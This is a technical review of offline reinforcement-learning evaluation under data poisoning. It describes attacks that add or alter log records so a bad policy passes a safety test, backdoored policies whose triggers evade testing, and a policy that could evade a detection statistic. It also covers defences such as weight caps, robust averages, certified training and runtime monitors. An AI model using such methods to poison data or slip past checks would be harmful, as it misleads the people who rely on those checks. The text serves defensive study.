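The author also compared that hacker with an honest policy whose importance weights varied about as much. Four of six statistics could separate the two policies. However, none passed a test, set in advance, that required it to track the gap between the flawed and true scores more closely than it tracked distance from the log. A simpler measure looked more promising: how often a policy chose words that the logging policy would pick almost only through random exploration. Hackers chose such words 15–16% of the time, compared with at most 5% for honest policies. The author noticed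 this pattern after seeing the results, and a hacker that exploited ordinary words could evade the measure.

Direct tests can also mislead. In one, a model that had passed certification appeared to be a hacker because its true score was measured at 0.051 below the starting model's. Two repetitions of the same training, compared more precisely, gave differences of −0.002 and +0.002, and the author withdrew the result.

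## Corrupted data that shifts the estimate, and ways to protect the test

Random error in an offline estimate comes from which patients happened to enter the log. Typing errors, faulty sensors and wrong timestamps can also make the estimate wrong by accidentally corrupting the records. In data poisoning, somebody deliberately changes or adds records to move the estimate, perhaps to get a bad policy approved.

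A confidence interval accounts only for random error. Suppose a clinic has treated a million patients under the doctor's rule, with a true mean return of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The 95% interval extends about 0.0006 either side of the estimate. If 1% of the records are false and show a perfect return of 1, the estimate is about 0.004 too high, so the interval almost certainly misses the true value. With more patients and the same share of false records, the interval would narrow but the error would stay at about 0.004.

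### How far one record can move an estimate

The influence of a record is the change in the estimate when the analyst removes that record. For ordinary importance sampling, let $X_j=w_jG_j$ be the weighted return of episode $j$. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, give its influence as

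$$I_j=\hat J_{-j}-\hat J=\frac{\hat J-X_j}{n-1}$$

where $\hat J_{-j}$ is the estimate without episode $j$. (An influence function can also measure how fast the estimate changes as a record's contents change slightly.) Squaring these influences and adding them up gives

$$\sum_j I_j^2=\frac{\sum_j (X_j-\hat J)^2}{(n-1)^2}=\frac{S^2}{n-1}$$

where $S^2$ is the sample variance of the weighted returns. This is almost exactly $S^2/n$, the usual estimate of the estimator's variance. High variance and fragility therefore have the same cause when a few records dominate the sum. In the ten-decision clinic, these are the very few patients who match the doctor's rule every week.

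Suppose somebody adds one false episode with ten matches and a return of 1. Its weight is 357, so it raises the ordinary estimate computed from 1,000 real records by about 0.36. A real patient with the same treatments and outcome would have the same effect, so a large jump doesn't show that a record is false.

| Estimator | Average estimate from a clean log | Rise from one false episode |
|---|---|---|
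| Ordinary importance sampling | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Weighted importance sampling | about 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Weights capped at 50 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Weights capped at 10 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

A cap of 10 nearly removes the effect of the false episode, but it also discards 63% of the total weight, which makes the estimate 0.38 too low. Even if the rule gave every patient a perfect return of 1, its average estimate would be only 0.37. A test that requires 0.60 would reject the rule and every worse policy that uses the same treatment probabilities.

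An estimate with low variance can still depend heavily on a few records. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) shows that removing less than 1% of the sample can reverse findings from high-profile economics studies, even when their standard errors are small. Random errors partly cancel, but an analyst looking for the worst case can remove records that all push the estimate in the same direction.

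### Showing influential records to a doctor

Gottesman and colleagues use influence to decide which records an expert should check. They apply it mainly to a version of FQE that predicts the future reward of a state and action by averaging over similar ones in the log. The method flags any transition whose removal would change the estimate by more than 5%, and a doctor judges whether it shows a typical response to treatment. If a flagged transition leads to a state where the log has no similar records of the action the target policy would take, the method reports that the log can't support an evaluation, without a doctor's review.

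They tested the method on a cancer simulator. With plenty of data, it flagged nothing and the estimate was within 1% of the true value. With less data, it found an influential sequence that led to a dead end, and the error was 38%. When patients' responses varied somewhat, the flagged transitions were typical and a doctor would accept them, and the error was 8%. When extreme outliers drove the estimate, the error was 23%, and a doctor could have seen that the flagged patients were unusual.

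Gottesman and colleagues also evaluated a policy for treating low blood pressure, using 6,863 transitions from 346 intensive-care patients. The method flagged six transitions for an intensive-care doctor to review. One had a 29% influence on the estimate. The patient's blood pressure appeared to drop sharply, but nobody gave any treatment, and the patient was alert with otherwise stable readings. The doctor concluded that the reading was either a measurement error or a brief drop of no clinical importance. Replacing the reading with the last normal value removed the excess influence. In another case, treatment seemed to come too late after a patient deteriorated, which the doctor attributed to a wrong timestamp.

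This check works well for accidental errors in single records. It is weaker against an attacker, who could spread the change over many records and keep each one's influence below 5%. It can also miss two nearly identical false records, because removing either one leaves the other in place. A log that passes the check with one estimator may fail it with another. On the same cancer data, the five most influential episodes differed across three importance sampling methods.

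### Small changes to many records

In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured how far an attacker could shift the estimate by slightly altering the recorded states. Their attacker knows the log, the target policy and the estimation method, but can change only a limited share of the records, each by a limited amount. They tested five estimators on five simulated tasks: cancer treatment, HIV treatment, grid navigation, balancing a pole on a cart, and driving a car out of a valley.

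One of the estimators, Bellman residual minimisation, fits a value function by making the two sides of the Bellman equation agree as closely as possible. The others use importance weights. The analyst has to estimate the behaviour policy from the same altered records, so changing the states also changes the weights. The table gives the error as a percentage of the original estimate, with 95% intervals from ten runs.

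| Task | Bellman residual | Weighted importance sampling | Per-decision | Per-decision, normalised | Weighted doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.9–1.0 | 0.7 | 9–11 | 0.5–0.6 | 3–4 |
| HIV | 343–441 | 0–0.1 | 1–2 | 0.1–0.2 | 140–893 |
| Grid | 95–98 | 0 | 97–98 | 0 | 26–27 |
| Pole on a cart | 0 | below 0.1 | 4–41 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Car in a valley | below 0.1 | 100 | 98–100 | 47–99 | below 0.1 |

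No estimator was safe in all five tasks. The two self-normalised estimators (weighted importance sampling and normalised per-decision weighting) were usually the steadiest, and Lobo and colleagues suggest that normalising reduces the importance of any single record. In the car task, however, both had large errors, while the two methods that fit a value function were almost unaffected.

The paper gives conflicting figures for the share of altered records. Its text reports errors above 340% in the HIV task from corrupting 3–5% of the states, but the summary table's caption gives $\alpha=1.0$, which would mean every record, since the paper defines $\alpha$ as a fraction. The caption is probably a misprint, because an appendix reports HIV errors close to the table's range (334% and 427%) for Bellman residual minimisation with $\alpha=0.05$ and changes of the same size. The settings listed for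 the HIV task suggest that the changes pushed the estimate down, which would lead a clinic to reject a good policy.

Random changes of the same size caused hardly any error by comparison. So if an estimate barely moves when an analyst adds random noise to the log, that is some evidence that it can withstand accidental corruption, but very little that it can withstand poisoning.

Two standard outlier filters did not reliably separate altered records from genuine ones in logs altered to mislead the weighted doubly robust estimator. The first filter caught every altered record in the cancer task, but also flagged 26% of the genuine ones. At that rate, removing 50 altered records from a log of 1,000 would also discard about 247 genuine ones. The same filter flagged 90% of genuine records in the grid task and missed more than half of the altered ones in the HIV task. The second filter caught no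 more than 8% of altered records in any of the three tasks.

Lobo and colleagues also made the HIV behaviour policy more random, so it differed more from the target policy. The doubly robust error rose from 118% to 1,489%, and the Bellman residual error from 334% to 427%. The authors expected this, because a larger mismatch increases variance. But the already tiny errors of the two self-normalised estimators fell slightly. These results come from five trials and estimators with linear value functions, so they don't show how a large neural network would respond.

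### Adding false episodes to a safety test

Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, asked how easily made-up episodes in the test data could cause a Seldonian safety test to accept a bad policy. Their attacker knows everything the test uses and can add $k$ made-up episodes to the $n$ real ones.

They measure security with a number $\alpha$. Suppose the target policy is worse than current practice, which is worth $J(\pi_b)$. A test is $\alpha$-secure if, for every possible choice of $k$ false episodes,

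$$\Pr\big(\text{the policy passes with required level } J(\pi_b)+\alpha\big)<\delta$$

Raising the required level by $\alpha$ is enough to restore the original error rate, and the test is more secure when $\alpha$ is smaller.

For ordinary importance sampling with Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin is $w_{\max}\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$, the required $\alpha$ has two parts. False episodes with the largest possible weight and a return of 1 raise the average by at most $w_{\max}k/(n+k)$. They also make the log longer, which narrows the margin slightly. Adding the two effects gives

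$$\alpha'=w_{\max}\left(\frac{k}{n+k}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(n+k)}}\right)$$

For the clinic, with one false episode among 1,000 real ones, $\alpha'$ is about 0.36. With longer episodes it grows exponentially, because $w_{\max}$ does.

Ozisik and Thomas tested this on a small grid world and a simulator of type 1 diabetes, with 1,500 real episodes in each. In the grid world, current practice had a value of 0.797 and the bad policy 0.728. In the diabetes task, the values were 0.218 and 0.145. In both tasks, the bad policy began to pass the ordinary test after 49 false episodes were added, or 3.2% of the enlarged log.

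It is no coincidence that both tasks gave the same number. When the largest weight is huge, the policies' true values hardly affect the result, and the bound passes any realistic level once

$$k>\sqrt{\frac{(n+k)\ln(1/\delta)}{2}}$$

With 1,500 real episodes and 95% confidence, the smallest such $k$ is 49. With a million real episodes, it is about 1,225, or 0.12% of the log. A larger log therefore takes more false episodes to overcome, but they make up a much smaller share of it. With 1,500 real episodes, the test withstands up to 48 false ones only because its margin is so wide that it would also reject almost any good policy.

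With weighted importance sampling, a single false episode was enough in both tasks. The same could happen at the clinic. If the doctor's rule is really worth 0.55, one false episode with weight 357 raises a typical estimate to about 0.67. The estimate can't exceed 1, so the test subtracts a margin of only 0.04. That leaves a bound of 0.63, which is above the required 0.60, so the clinic adopts a rule that is worse than its current treatment.

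That test has no valid 95% guarantee even with clean data, because normalising makes the weighted returns depend on one another and Hoeffding's inequality requires independence. Ozisik and Thomas therefore use a weaker definition for it, requiring only that false episodes don't make a bad policy more likely to pass than it was on the clean log. They also warn against concluding that ordinary importance sampling is more robust. The weighted estimate is closer to the truth, so a smaller increase is enough to raise it above the required level.

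### Panacea

Panacea, the defence that Ozisik and Thomas propose, caps the importance weights. The user chooses the largest acceptable shift $\alpha$ and gives an upper limit $k$ on the number of false episodes. For ordinary importance sampling, the algorithm solves the formula for $\alpha'$ to find the cap:

$$c=\frac{\alpha}{\dfrac{k}{n+k}+\sqrt{\dfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}-\sqrt{\dfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(n+k)}}}$$

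If the data really contain no more than $k$ false episodes, those episodes can't raise the lower bound by more than $\alpha$. This holds even if the false episodes can't be identified and the attacker knows about the cap. The algorithm needs both policies' action probabilities to compute the weights.

The guarantee can weaken the test. To limit the effect of five false episodes to 0.05, the clinic needs a cap of about 9.9, almost the same as the cap of 10 that made the estimate 0.38 too low. After the test subtracts its margin, even a perfect policy has a lower bound of about zero. With this cap, 20 false episodes can still raise the bound by about 0.20.

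The table shows how many false episodes it took to raise the average lower bound above the value of current practice. The researchers gave Panacea the true number of false episodes each time. A dash means the bound stayed below that value in all tests, which used up to about 150 false episodes.

| Test | Grid world | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no Panacea | 49 | 49 |
| Ordinary, $\alpha=0.1$ | – | – |
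| Ordinary, $\alpha=0.5$ | 68 | 59 |
| Ordinary, $\alpha=1$ | 55 | 53 |
| Ordinary, $\alpha=5$ | 50 | 49 |
| Weighted, no Panacea | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted, $\alpha=0.01$ | – | 65 |
| Weighted, $\alpha=0.5$ | – | 65 |
| Weighted, $\alpha=1$ | – | 1 |

Panacea helped most when $\alpha$ was small. Values of 1 or more give no useful guarantee, since every policy is worth between 0 and 1. The experiments used only policies worse than current practice, so they don't measure how many good policies Panacea would reject. Ozisik and Thomas acknowledge that a lower cap makes the algorithm more likely to keep the current policy.

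In the paper's public reviews from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020), one reviewer found it odd that the attacker targets only the safety test and not the data used to choose the candidate policy. The final paper responds that safety violations come mainly from the test. Corrupting the selection data can make bad candidates more common, but the definition already assumes a bad candidate. This reply is sound if the attacker can't reach the test data, because a valid test then approves at most 5% of candidates even if all of them are bad. A clinic that keeps both sets of records in one database can't rely on this, because an attacker who gets in could corrupt both.

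Another reviewer asked whether the worst case is much worse than realistic data problems, and a third doubted that users could find a good upper limit on the number of false episodes. Ozisik and Thomas suggest using the known error rates of the software that prepares the data. That could work for accidental errors, such as misread handwriting, but those rates don't indicate how many records an attacker would add. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer recommended telling readers that a mathematical guarantee doesn't replace medical oversight, and the final paper includes this warning.

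### Averages that resist false records

Statisticians have long used averages that a few extreme values can't move far. Median-of-means divides the records into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. As long as false records affect fewer than half the groups, they can't move the median outside the range of the clean groups' averages. *Robust Offline Reinforcement learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2023) uses this method in both offline evaluation and offline learning to handle occasional extreme rewards.

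Temporal-difference learning adjusts its value predictions after every step. In *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, Maity and Mitra (2025) study the case where an attacker has a small probability $\epsilon$ of replacing each reward. Without protection, the attacker can make these predictions converge to any values, however small $\epsilon$ is. For example, if the true reward is always 0.1 and one reward in 1,000 is a false 100, the average reward doubles to about 0.2, and so does the estimated value.

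Their robust version applies median-of-means to the whole history of rewards. Its mean squared error falls as data accumulate, down to a floor that is proportional to $\epsilon$ and doesn't depend on how extreme the false rewards are. They also prove that no method can avoid such a floor in general. In the worst case, every estimator has at least a 50% chance of an error of at least a constant times

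$$\frac{\rho\sqrt{\epsilon}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\rho$ is the limit on the standard deviation of the genuine rewards. The method needs to know $\epsilon$, and the data must come from the policy under evaluation, so there are no importance weights.

Importance weights make the problem much harder, because false records are harder to detect when genuine data vary widely. Maity and Mitra note that robust estimation of an ordinary average has a similar floor on its error, which also grows with the spread of the genuine data. The clinic's weighted returns have a standard deviation of about 7.9. If one record in 1,000 is false, the floor is $7.9\times\sqrt{0.001}$, or about 0.25, multiplied by an unknown constant. This is a worst case over all distributions with that standard deviation, so the clinic's own floor could be lower.

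Robust averages also tend to discard the genuine records that matter most. Suppose the clinic splits its 1,000 weighted returns into 20 groups of 50. Most groups contain no patient with nine or ten matches, although such patients would account for 74% of episodes under the doctor's rule. The median of the group averages is therefore roughly 0.25, while the policy's true value is 0.60.

A trimmed mean does even worse here. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) describes a version that uses half the records to set a lower and an upper limit, clips the values in the other half to those limits, and averages them. This version also requires knowing the share of false records. The formula in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (2026) would trim about 11% at each end of the clinic's log, and the estimate would fall to about 0.05. The constants in that formula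 were chosen for a proof, and an analyst could trim less, but trimming even the top 1% removes most of the evidence about the doctor's rule.

These methods suit FQE better because it works with ordinary rewards and predictions instead of products of ratios. In *Trimmed sample means for robust uniform mean estimation and regression*, Oliveira and Resende (2023) found that a trimmed version of linear regression often beat both least squares and median-of-means methods on artificial data. *Online Estimation and Inference for Robust Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a smooth version of the Huber loss, which treats small errors much as least squares does but penalises large ones less. The paper also provides confidence intervals when some rewards are outliers.

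Some newer estimators keep the importance weights but limit their effect. For one-decision problems, *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) replaces the average of the weighted returns with

$$\frac1\lambda\ln\left(\frac1n\sum_i e^{\lambda w_iG_i}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is negative, so a very large weighted return adds almost nothing to the sum. Applied to the clinic's ten-decision log with $\lambda=-0.1$, it would limit the rise from one false episode to 0.01, but value the policy at about 0.23 instead of 0.60. This is nearly the same exchange as a cap of 10. The estimator is intended for noisy rewards and estimated behaviour probabilities, and should cost less when the weights are moderate. Spear, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits*, also for one decision, report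 that their bounded estimator outperforms weighted importance sampling, particularly when the analyst's model of the behaviour policy is wrong. That is protection against a modelling mistake, not against an attacker.

The overall share of false records can also be misleading. Suppose a log of 1,000 patients contains only ten very sick patients who didn't receive the drug, and five of those ten records are false. The false share is 0.5% overall but 50% in this group, and no robust average can reliably separate the genuine half from the false half. *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, which covers learning from several data sources, therefore sets a limit on the share of corrupt sources for each state and action, in addition to its coverage requirement. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye and Yang, 2023) likewise needs both adequate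 coverage and a known total amount of corruption to guarantee a good learned policy. With linear models, corruption adds an error proportional to its total amount times the number of features, divided by the number of episodes, which matches the best possible rate.

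## Damaged policies that pass evaluation, and defences against them

Training on false records can also damage the policy itself. Even if a team then tests the policy fairly, by running it in the real environment and averaging the returns, a damaged policy can pass for any of three reasons.

A damaged policy can pass evaluation if the test has too few episodes, because chance can hide a real drop in performance. It can also pass if the test never includes the conditions that cause the harm. For example, a backdoor is behaviour planted in a policy that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Or the policy may be as good as it looks and become worse only when the team trains it further. More episodes help if chance is the problem, but not if the trigger never appears in testing or the harm doesn't exist yet.

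### How many episodes it takes to see a drop

Suppose the team knows that a sound policy is worth $\mu_0$, and wants to detect a new policy that is worse by $d$. As before, the average of $n$ episodes has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt n$. If the team raises an alarm whenever the average is more than 1.645 standard errors below $\mu_0$, a sound policy causes a false alarm 5% of the time. To catch a damaged policy 80% of the time, the alarm level must also be 0.842 standard errors above that policy's true value. These two distances add up to $d$:

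$$(1.645+0.842)\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}=d\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\approx6.2\left(\frac{\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

The table assumes that the sound policy's value $\mu_0$ is known and that $\sigma=20$ on a scale from 0 to 100. If the team has to measure the sound policy too, the variance of the difference between the two averages is twice as large. Each policy then needs twice as many episodes, so the total is four times as large.

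| Drop to detect | Episodes, known baseline | Episodes for each of two measured policies | Total for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| 5 points | 99 | 198 | 396 |
| 2 points | 619 | 1,237 | 2,474 |

In the clinic, where $\sigma$ is 0.3, detecting a drop of 0.05 from a known baseline takes 223 patients. An offline estimate with a standard deviation of 0.1 reaches 80% power only for drops of about 0.25 or more.

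A poorly measured baseline also limits every later test. If the team ran the sound policy for only 20 episodes, its average has a standard error of 4.5 points. Even with unlimited testing of the new policy, the team would then detect a 10-point drop only 72% of the time.

### Triggers that the test never meets

*BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports how backdoored policies performed with and without their triggers, averaged over 1,000 episodes in each case. The first four tasks are Atari games. In the last task, several agents cooperate, and its figures are win rates.

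| Task | Trigger absent | Trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 33 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 114 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 141 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 |
| Cooperative task | 99% | 22% |

The ordinary Breakout returns have a reported spread of 125. If that is the standard deviation of one episode's return, averaging 1,000 episodes gives a standard error of about 4 points. Even an average this precise would not reveal the backdoor, though a single episode with the trigger present usually would.

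Some triggers might occur by accident. If a trigger appeared in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary Breakout episodes, it would lower the average score by only 0.4 points, and detecting that drop would take about 570,000 episodes. But 3,000 episodes would very probably include the trigger at least once, so a team that watches its worst episodes has a much better chance of finding the backdoor than one that looks only at the average. Ordinary testing won't find a trigger that only an attacker would produce.

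### Harm that appears during later training

Yu, Kang and Zhang, in *Poisoning Offline Reinforcement Learning to Promote Distributional Shift in Online Finetuning*, consider an attacker who alters some of the rewards in a log to produce a policy that performs normally after offline training but gets much worse soon after online training begins. The paper was published at the 2024 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence under a new title, *Offline Reward Perturbation Boosts Distributional Shift in Online RL*. The published abstract limits the claim to "critic-regularized" offline learning, in which the algorithm constrains its own value estimates, as conservative Q-learning does.

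Their argument for how to define a stealthy attack has three premises.

1. If the policy performed badly after offline training, the team would notice and would not go on to train it online.
2. Offline estimates vary too much to show how well the policy performs.
3. The right measure is therefore the return the policy would get in the real environment without any updates. In practice neither the team nor the attacker can run this test, and neither side's algorithm uses the result.

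An attack is then stealthy if the policy would do about as well in this hypothetical test as one trained on clean data.

The premises don't fit together well. If offline estimates are too noisy and nobody can run an online test, the team would struggle to notice a bad policy. The definition still makes sense as a demanding standard, because a policy whose true performance is intact will pass any fair test of ordinary performance, however precise. A real attacker might not need to meet it. If the clinic relied on an offline estimate with a standard deviation of 0.1, it would miss a drop of 0.10 about three times in four.

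Whether the first premise holds depends on what the team expects. Teams often train online because offline performance is poor, and Yu, Kang and Zhang themselves write that policies trained purely offline are generally not effective. In one of the studies by Bozkurt and colleagues, training went ahead even though the best pretrained policies scored below 30 out of 100. A team would stop a policy only if it knew roughly how well one trained on clean data would have performed, and the paper assumes that the team may have no clean data.

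The second premise is true of some estimators. Importance weighting doesn't work for episodes of 1,000 steps, but FQE has sometimes ranked policies very well, as it did for the object-stacking robot arm. The paper relies on offline evaluation's poor reputation and tests no estimators. Variance may not be the main problem here, because the altered rewards would bias the estimate.

The third premise is plausible for an attacker who has no access to the environment. It is much less plausible for the team, which is about to let the policy act there for tens of thousands of steps. The team could run the first 25 episodes without updating the policy. If those episodes would be too dangerous or expensive, so would online training. The researchers did run the test in their experiments, since the environments were simulated.

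However, the threat doesn't depend on the second or third premise. Even an exact online test would pass this policy, because it performs normally during the test.

The experiments covered a grid game and three simulated robots. Returns during offline training stayed close to those from clean data. Early in online training, they fell by 13% to 54% in the three tasks for which the paper gives figures, and the paper concludes that they eventually recover. Each result is an average of five training runs. A comparison of that size has 80% power only for differences of at least about 1.6 times the standard deviation between runs, so a moderate loss in offline returns could have gone undetected. The robot experiments used only one combination of offline and online algorithms.

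A drop at the start of online training is weak evidence of poisoning, because such drops are also common with clean data. Whatever the cause, the team can keep a copy of the pretrained policy, measure returns as training continues, and go back to the copy if they fall. This takes more episodes than a single test, because every check is another chance of a false alarm. With 20 checks, keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 5% means allowing 0.25% per check, and detecting a 10-point drop then takes 54 episodes instead of 25. The checks also have to continue for some time, because on one of the robots the drop that the paper describes came about 46,000 iterations into online training.

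### Learning from a log with false records

Corruption-robust learning tries to produce a good policy even if part of the log is false. It doesn't need online runs or an offline estimate of the finished policy's value. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) works out what such learning requires when an attacker can inspect the log and replace a share $\varepsilon$ of the transitions with anything.

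Some damage is unavoidable, because an attacker can concentrate the false records on a rare combination of state and action, as in the example of the ten very sick patients. With 50 combinations, at least one has no more than 2% of the records, so changing 1% of the log is enough to falsify half of that combination's records. In the worst case, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at least a constant times $dH\varepsilon$, however large the log is. Here $H$ is the number of decisions and $d$ is the number of features (in a small task, the number of combinations).

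If the log covers everything well, the learner doesn't need to know $\varepsilon$. With incomplete coverage it needs to know $\varepsilon$ or a tight upper limit on it, as an example with two drugs shows. Suppose 2% of the patients in a large log received drug A, which succeeded 75% of the time, and the rest received drug B, which succeeded 50% of the time. There are two possible explanations:

- The log is clean, and A is the better drug.
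- A really succeeds 25% of the time, and an attacker changed 1% of the log by turning half of A's records from failures into successes.

The log looks the same in both cases. A learner that treats it as clean chooses A and loses 0.25 per patient if the second explanation is true, while one that allows for 1% corruption chooses B and loses the same amount if the first is true. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, without full coverage, any algorithm that finds the best policy from enough clean data can be badly wrong on some corrupted log.

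The clinic could resolve the uncertainty with a small online test. If it gave A to ten new patients and chose A only if more than five improved, it would choose correctly at least 92% of the time under either explanation. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that $\varepsilon$ must be known because an offline learner can't test its current policy.

Their guarantee for incomplete coverage is also far too loose for a problem like the clinic's. However large the log, the limit on the loss contains the term

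$$\big((\sigma_r+H)H+H^2\sqrt d\big)\sqrt{d\,\kappa\,\varepsilon}$$

where $\sigma_r$ measures the noise in one reward and $\kappa$ is a version of concentrability. With ten decisions, four combinations, $\kappa$ of about 2.3 and 1% false records, this is about 90 symptom-free weeks out of a possible ten, before constants. Reducing the share of false records by a factor of 100 would reduce the term only by a factor of ten. They leave open whether evaluating a fixed policy can avoid the dependence on $d$.

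In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) altered 30% of the transitions in logs from three simulated robots, changing the state, action, reward or next state. Some changes were random, and others were designed to do harm. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which imitates the logged actions but gives more weight to those that seem to lead to higher rewards, held up better than most other methods.

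False next states were still a serious problem for IQL, because they produced a few extreme values for the value function to fit. Robust IQL reduces the influence of these extreme values with the Huber loss. It also rescales the states and fits several value functions, using a low estimate where they disagree. The table gives average scores on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.

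| Method | Random changes | Harmful changes |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 23.7 | 20.5 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 35.5 | 26.6 |
| IQL | 43.6 | 33.1 |
| Robust IQL | 60.0 | 56.2 |

When the walking robot's log contained random false next states, the modifications raised IQL's score from 17.7 to 78.2. But the modified version, Robust IQL, wasn't always the best choice, scoring 50.8 to conservative Q-learning's 78.0 when the attacker altered states in the Hopper log. Cloning ignores rewards and next states, so random changes lowered its score by only 0.4%, but it didn't score well on clean data either.

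Robust IQL can run without clean data and without knowing what share of the log is corrupted. This is consistent with the two-drug example, because Robust IQL has no guarantee that its loss disappears as the log grows if a fixed share of the entries is false. In the error bound that Yang and colleagues prove for ordinary IQL, the effect of corruption vanishes only if the total corruption grows more slowly than the log.

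The scores come from running each finished policy in a clean simulator, with four repetitions. A clinic couldn't tell from its own log whether the method had worked. It would also have to choose the method's settings, such as the number of value functions, using either an online test or an offline estimate from the corrupted log. Since the scores measure ordinary performance, they don't show whether the method removes backdoors.

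### Certified limits on the damage

A certified defence gives a mathematical guarantee that changing up to a certain number of records can do only limited harm. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, get this guarantee from voting. They split the logged episodes into, say, 50 groups, train a separate policy on each group, and let the policies vote on every action. Adding or removing one episode affects one group, and so at most one vote. Suppose 35 policies vote to brake and 15 to continue. Each changed vote can reduce the lead of 20 by two, so nine changes can't alter the decision. (Replacing an episode counts as two changes, a removal and an addition.)

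Bounding the loss of return is harder, because one altered action leads to different states and then to different votes. COPA finds every action that the altered votes could produce, follows each one, and takes the lowest resulting return. This requires an environment that the team can run, with a fixed starting state and no randomness, which a clinic does not have. The number of paths can also grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

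Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the search by adding random noise during training. They use differential privacy, a technique that ensures that changing a few records barely changes the probability of any particular result. If $\pi$ comes from the clean log and $\tilde\pi$ from an altered one, and returns lie between 0 and $b$, then

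$$J(\tilde\pi)\ \ge\ e^{-\epsilon}\big(J(\pi)-b\,\delta\big)$$

Here $J$ also averages over the randomness of training. The privacy parameters $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are smaller when training adds more noise, and larger when the guarantee covers more altered records. If $\delta$ is negligible, an $\epsilon$ of 0.69 guarantees at least about half the clean value. The method works in random environments and with continuous actions.

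The formula requires the value of the clean policy, which Liu, Cullen and colleagues measure online. They train 50 policies and run each for ten games. At their confidence level of 99.9%, the method subtracts up to 8.7% of the largest possible return to allow for measurement error. A measured average of 60 out of 100 is therefore reduced to about 51, and with $\epsilon=0.69$ the certified value is about 26. The certified value may be too high, because the calculation treats the 500 games as independent even though each policy plays ten of them. If the policies differ a lot, the effective sample size is closer to 50 and the allowance should be nearer 28%.

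A team that couldn't run its policies would have to use an offline lower bound. In the clinic, capping the weighted returns gave a typical lower bound of 0.10 for a policy with a value of 0.60, and halving that bound would certify a value of at least 0.05.

The table compares how many altered episodes each method can tolerate before an action might change, averaged over the steps of a game. All the policies use the same basic learning algorithm, a deep Q-network.

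| Training | Freeway return | Episodes tolerated | Breakout return | Episodes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 20.1 | – | 385 | – |
| Low noise | 16.9 | 33 | 367 | 3.2 |
| Medium noise | 16.6 | 59 | 321 | 7.6 |
| High noise | 16.0 | 102 | 268 | 16.9 |
| COPA | 16.4 | 10 | 326 | 6.6 |

Protection lowers a policy's performance even when nobody attacks. At similar returns, the new method tolerates nearly six times as many altered episodes as COPA in Freeway but only about 15% more in Breakout.

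The paper's headline comparison shows a much larger gap. It reports that the new method limits the loss to 50% with 7.17% of the Freeway episodes altered, compared with 0.008% for COPA. The new method's Freeway log has 976 episodes, so 0.008% would be less than a tenth of an episode, and COPA's figure must come from a larger log or a different way of counting. COPA's search also covered only the first 400 of 2,000 steps. For Breakout, the reported figures are 2.05% and 0.0075%.

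Both guarantees start from a clean log and limit what an attacker could achieve by changing it. A clinic that suspects its log is already corrupt can't assume a clean one. If it can run its policy for 500 episodes, it can measure ordinary performance directly, without a certificate.

A certificate could be more useful against harm that ordinary tests miss. Differential privacy limits the effect of altered records on anything computed from the policy, including its return when a trigger is present. If policies trained on the clean log perform well when the trigger is present, policies trained on a log with a few false records can't do much worse on average. In principle the limit also covers later online training, as long as that training doesn't reuse the old log. This condition is easy to break, and Yu, Kang and Zhang kept using the old log in their experiments. The returns in the table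 are for ordinary games after offline training, so they don't show how well the certificate would work against triggers or after online training.

### Monitoring a deployed policy

BehaviorGuard, the system that Yu, Yin and colleagues propose, watches the probabilities a policy gives to its actions while it runs. For each action $k$, it needs the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of that probability over runs known to be normal. The drift score at step $t$ is

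$$\mathrm{BDS}_t=\frac12\sum_k\left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. If an action usually has a probability of 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a probability of 0.40 is three standard deviations away and adds 4.5 to the score. The system flags a run if its scores are unusually high or contain too many rare values. If the score stays above a threshold for five steps in a row, the system starts to override the policy, replacing its action half the time with the most common action at that point in normal runs.

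The monitor needs no reward signal, offline estimate or retraining, but it does need normal runs for calibration. In the researchers' timing test, calibration on 1,000 episodes took 19 minutes. Running another 1,000 episodes took 16 minutes with the monitor and 14 without it.

On the Atari games, the detector's AUC was above 0.90, meaning it scored a backdoored run higher than a clean one more than 90% of the time. With the trigger present, overriding the policy raised the Breakout return from 33 to 518 and the Seaquest return from 141 to 1,656. Returns without the trigger didn't fall. The defended Breakout policy did better with the trigger than without it (518 against 465), so some of the gain may come from the replacement actions themselves and not from removing the backdoor's effect.

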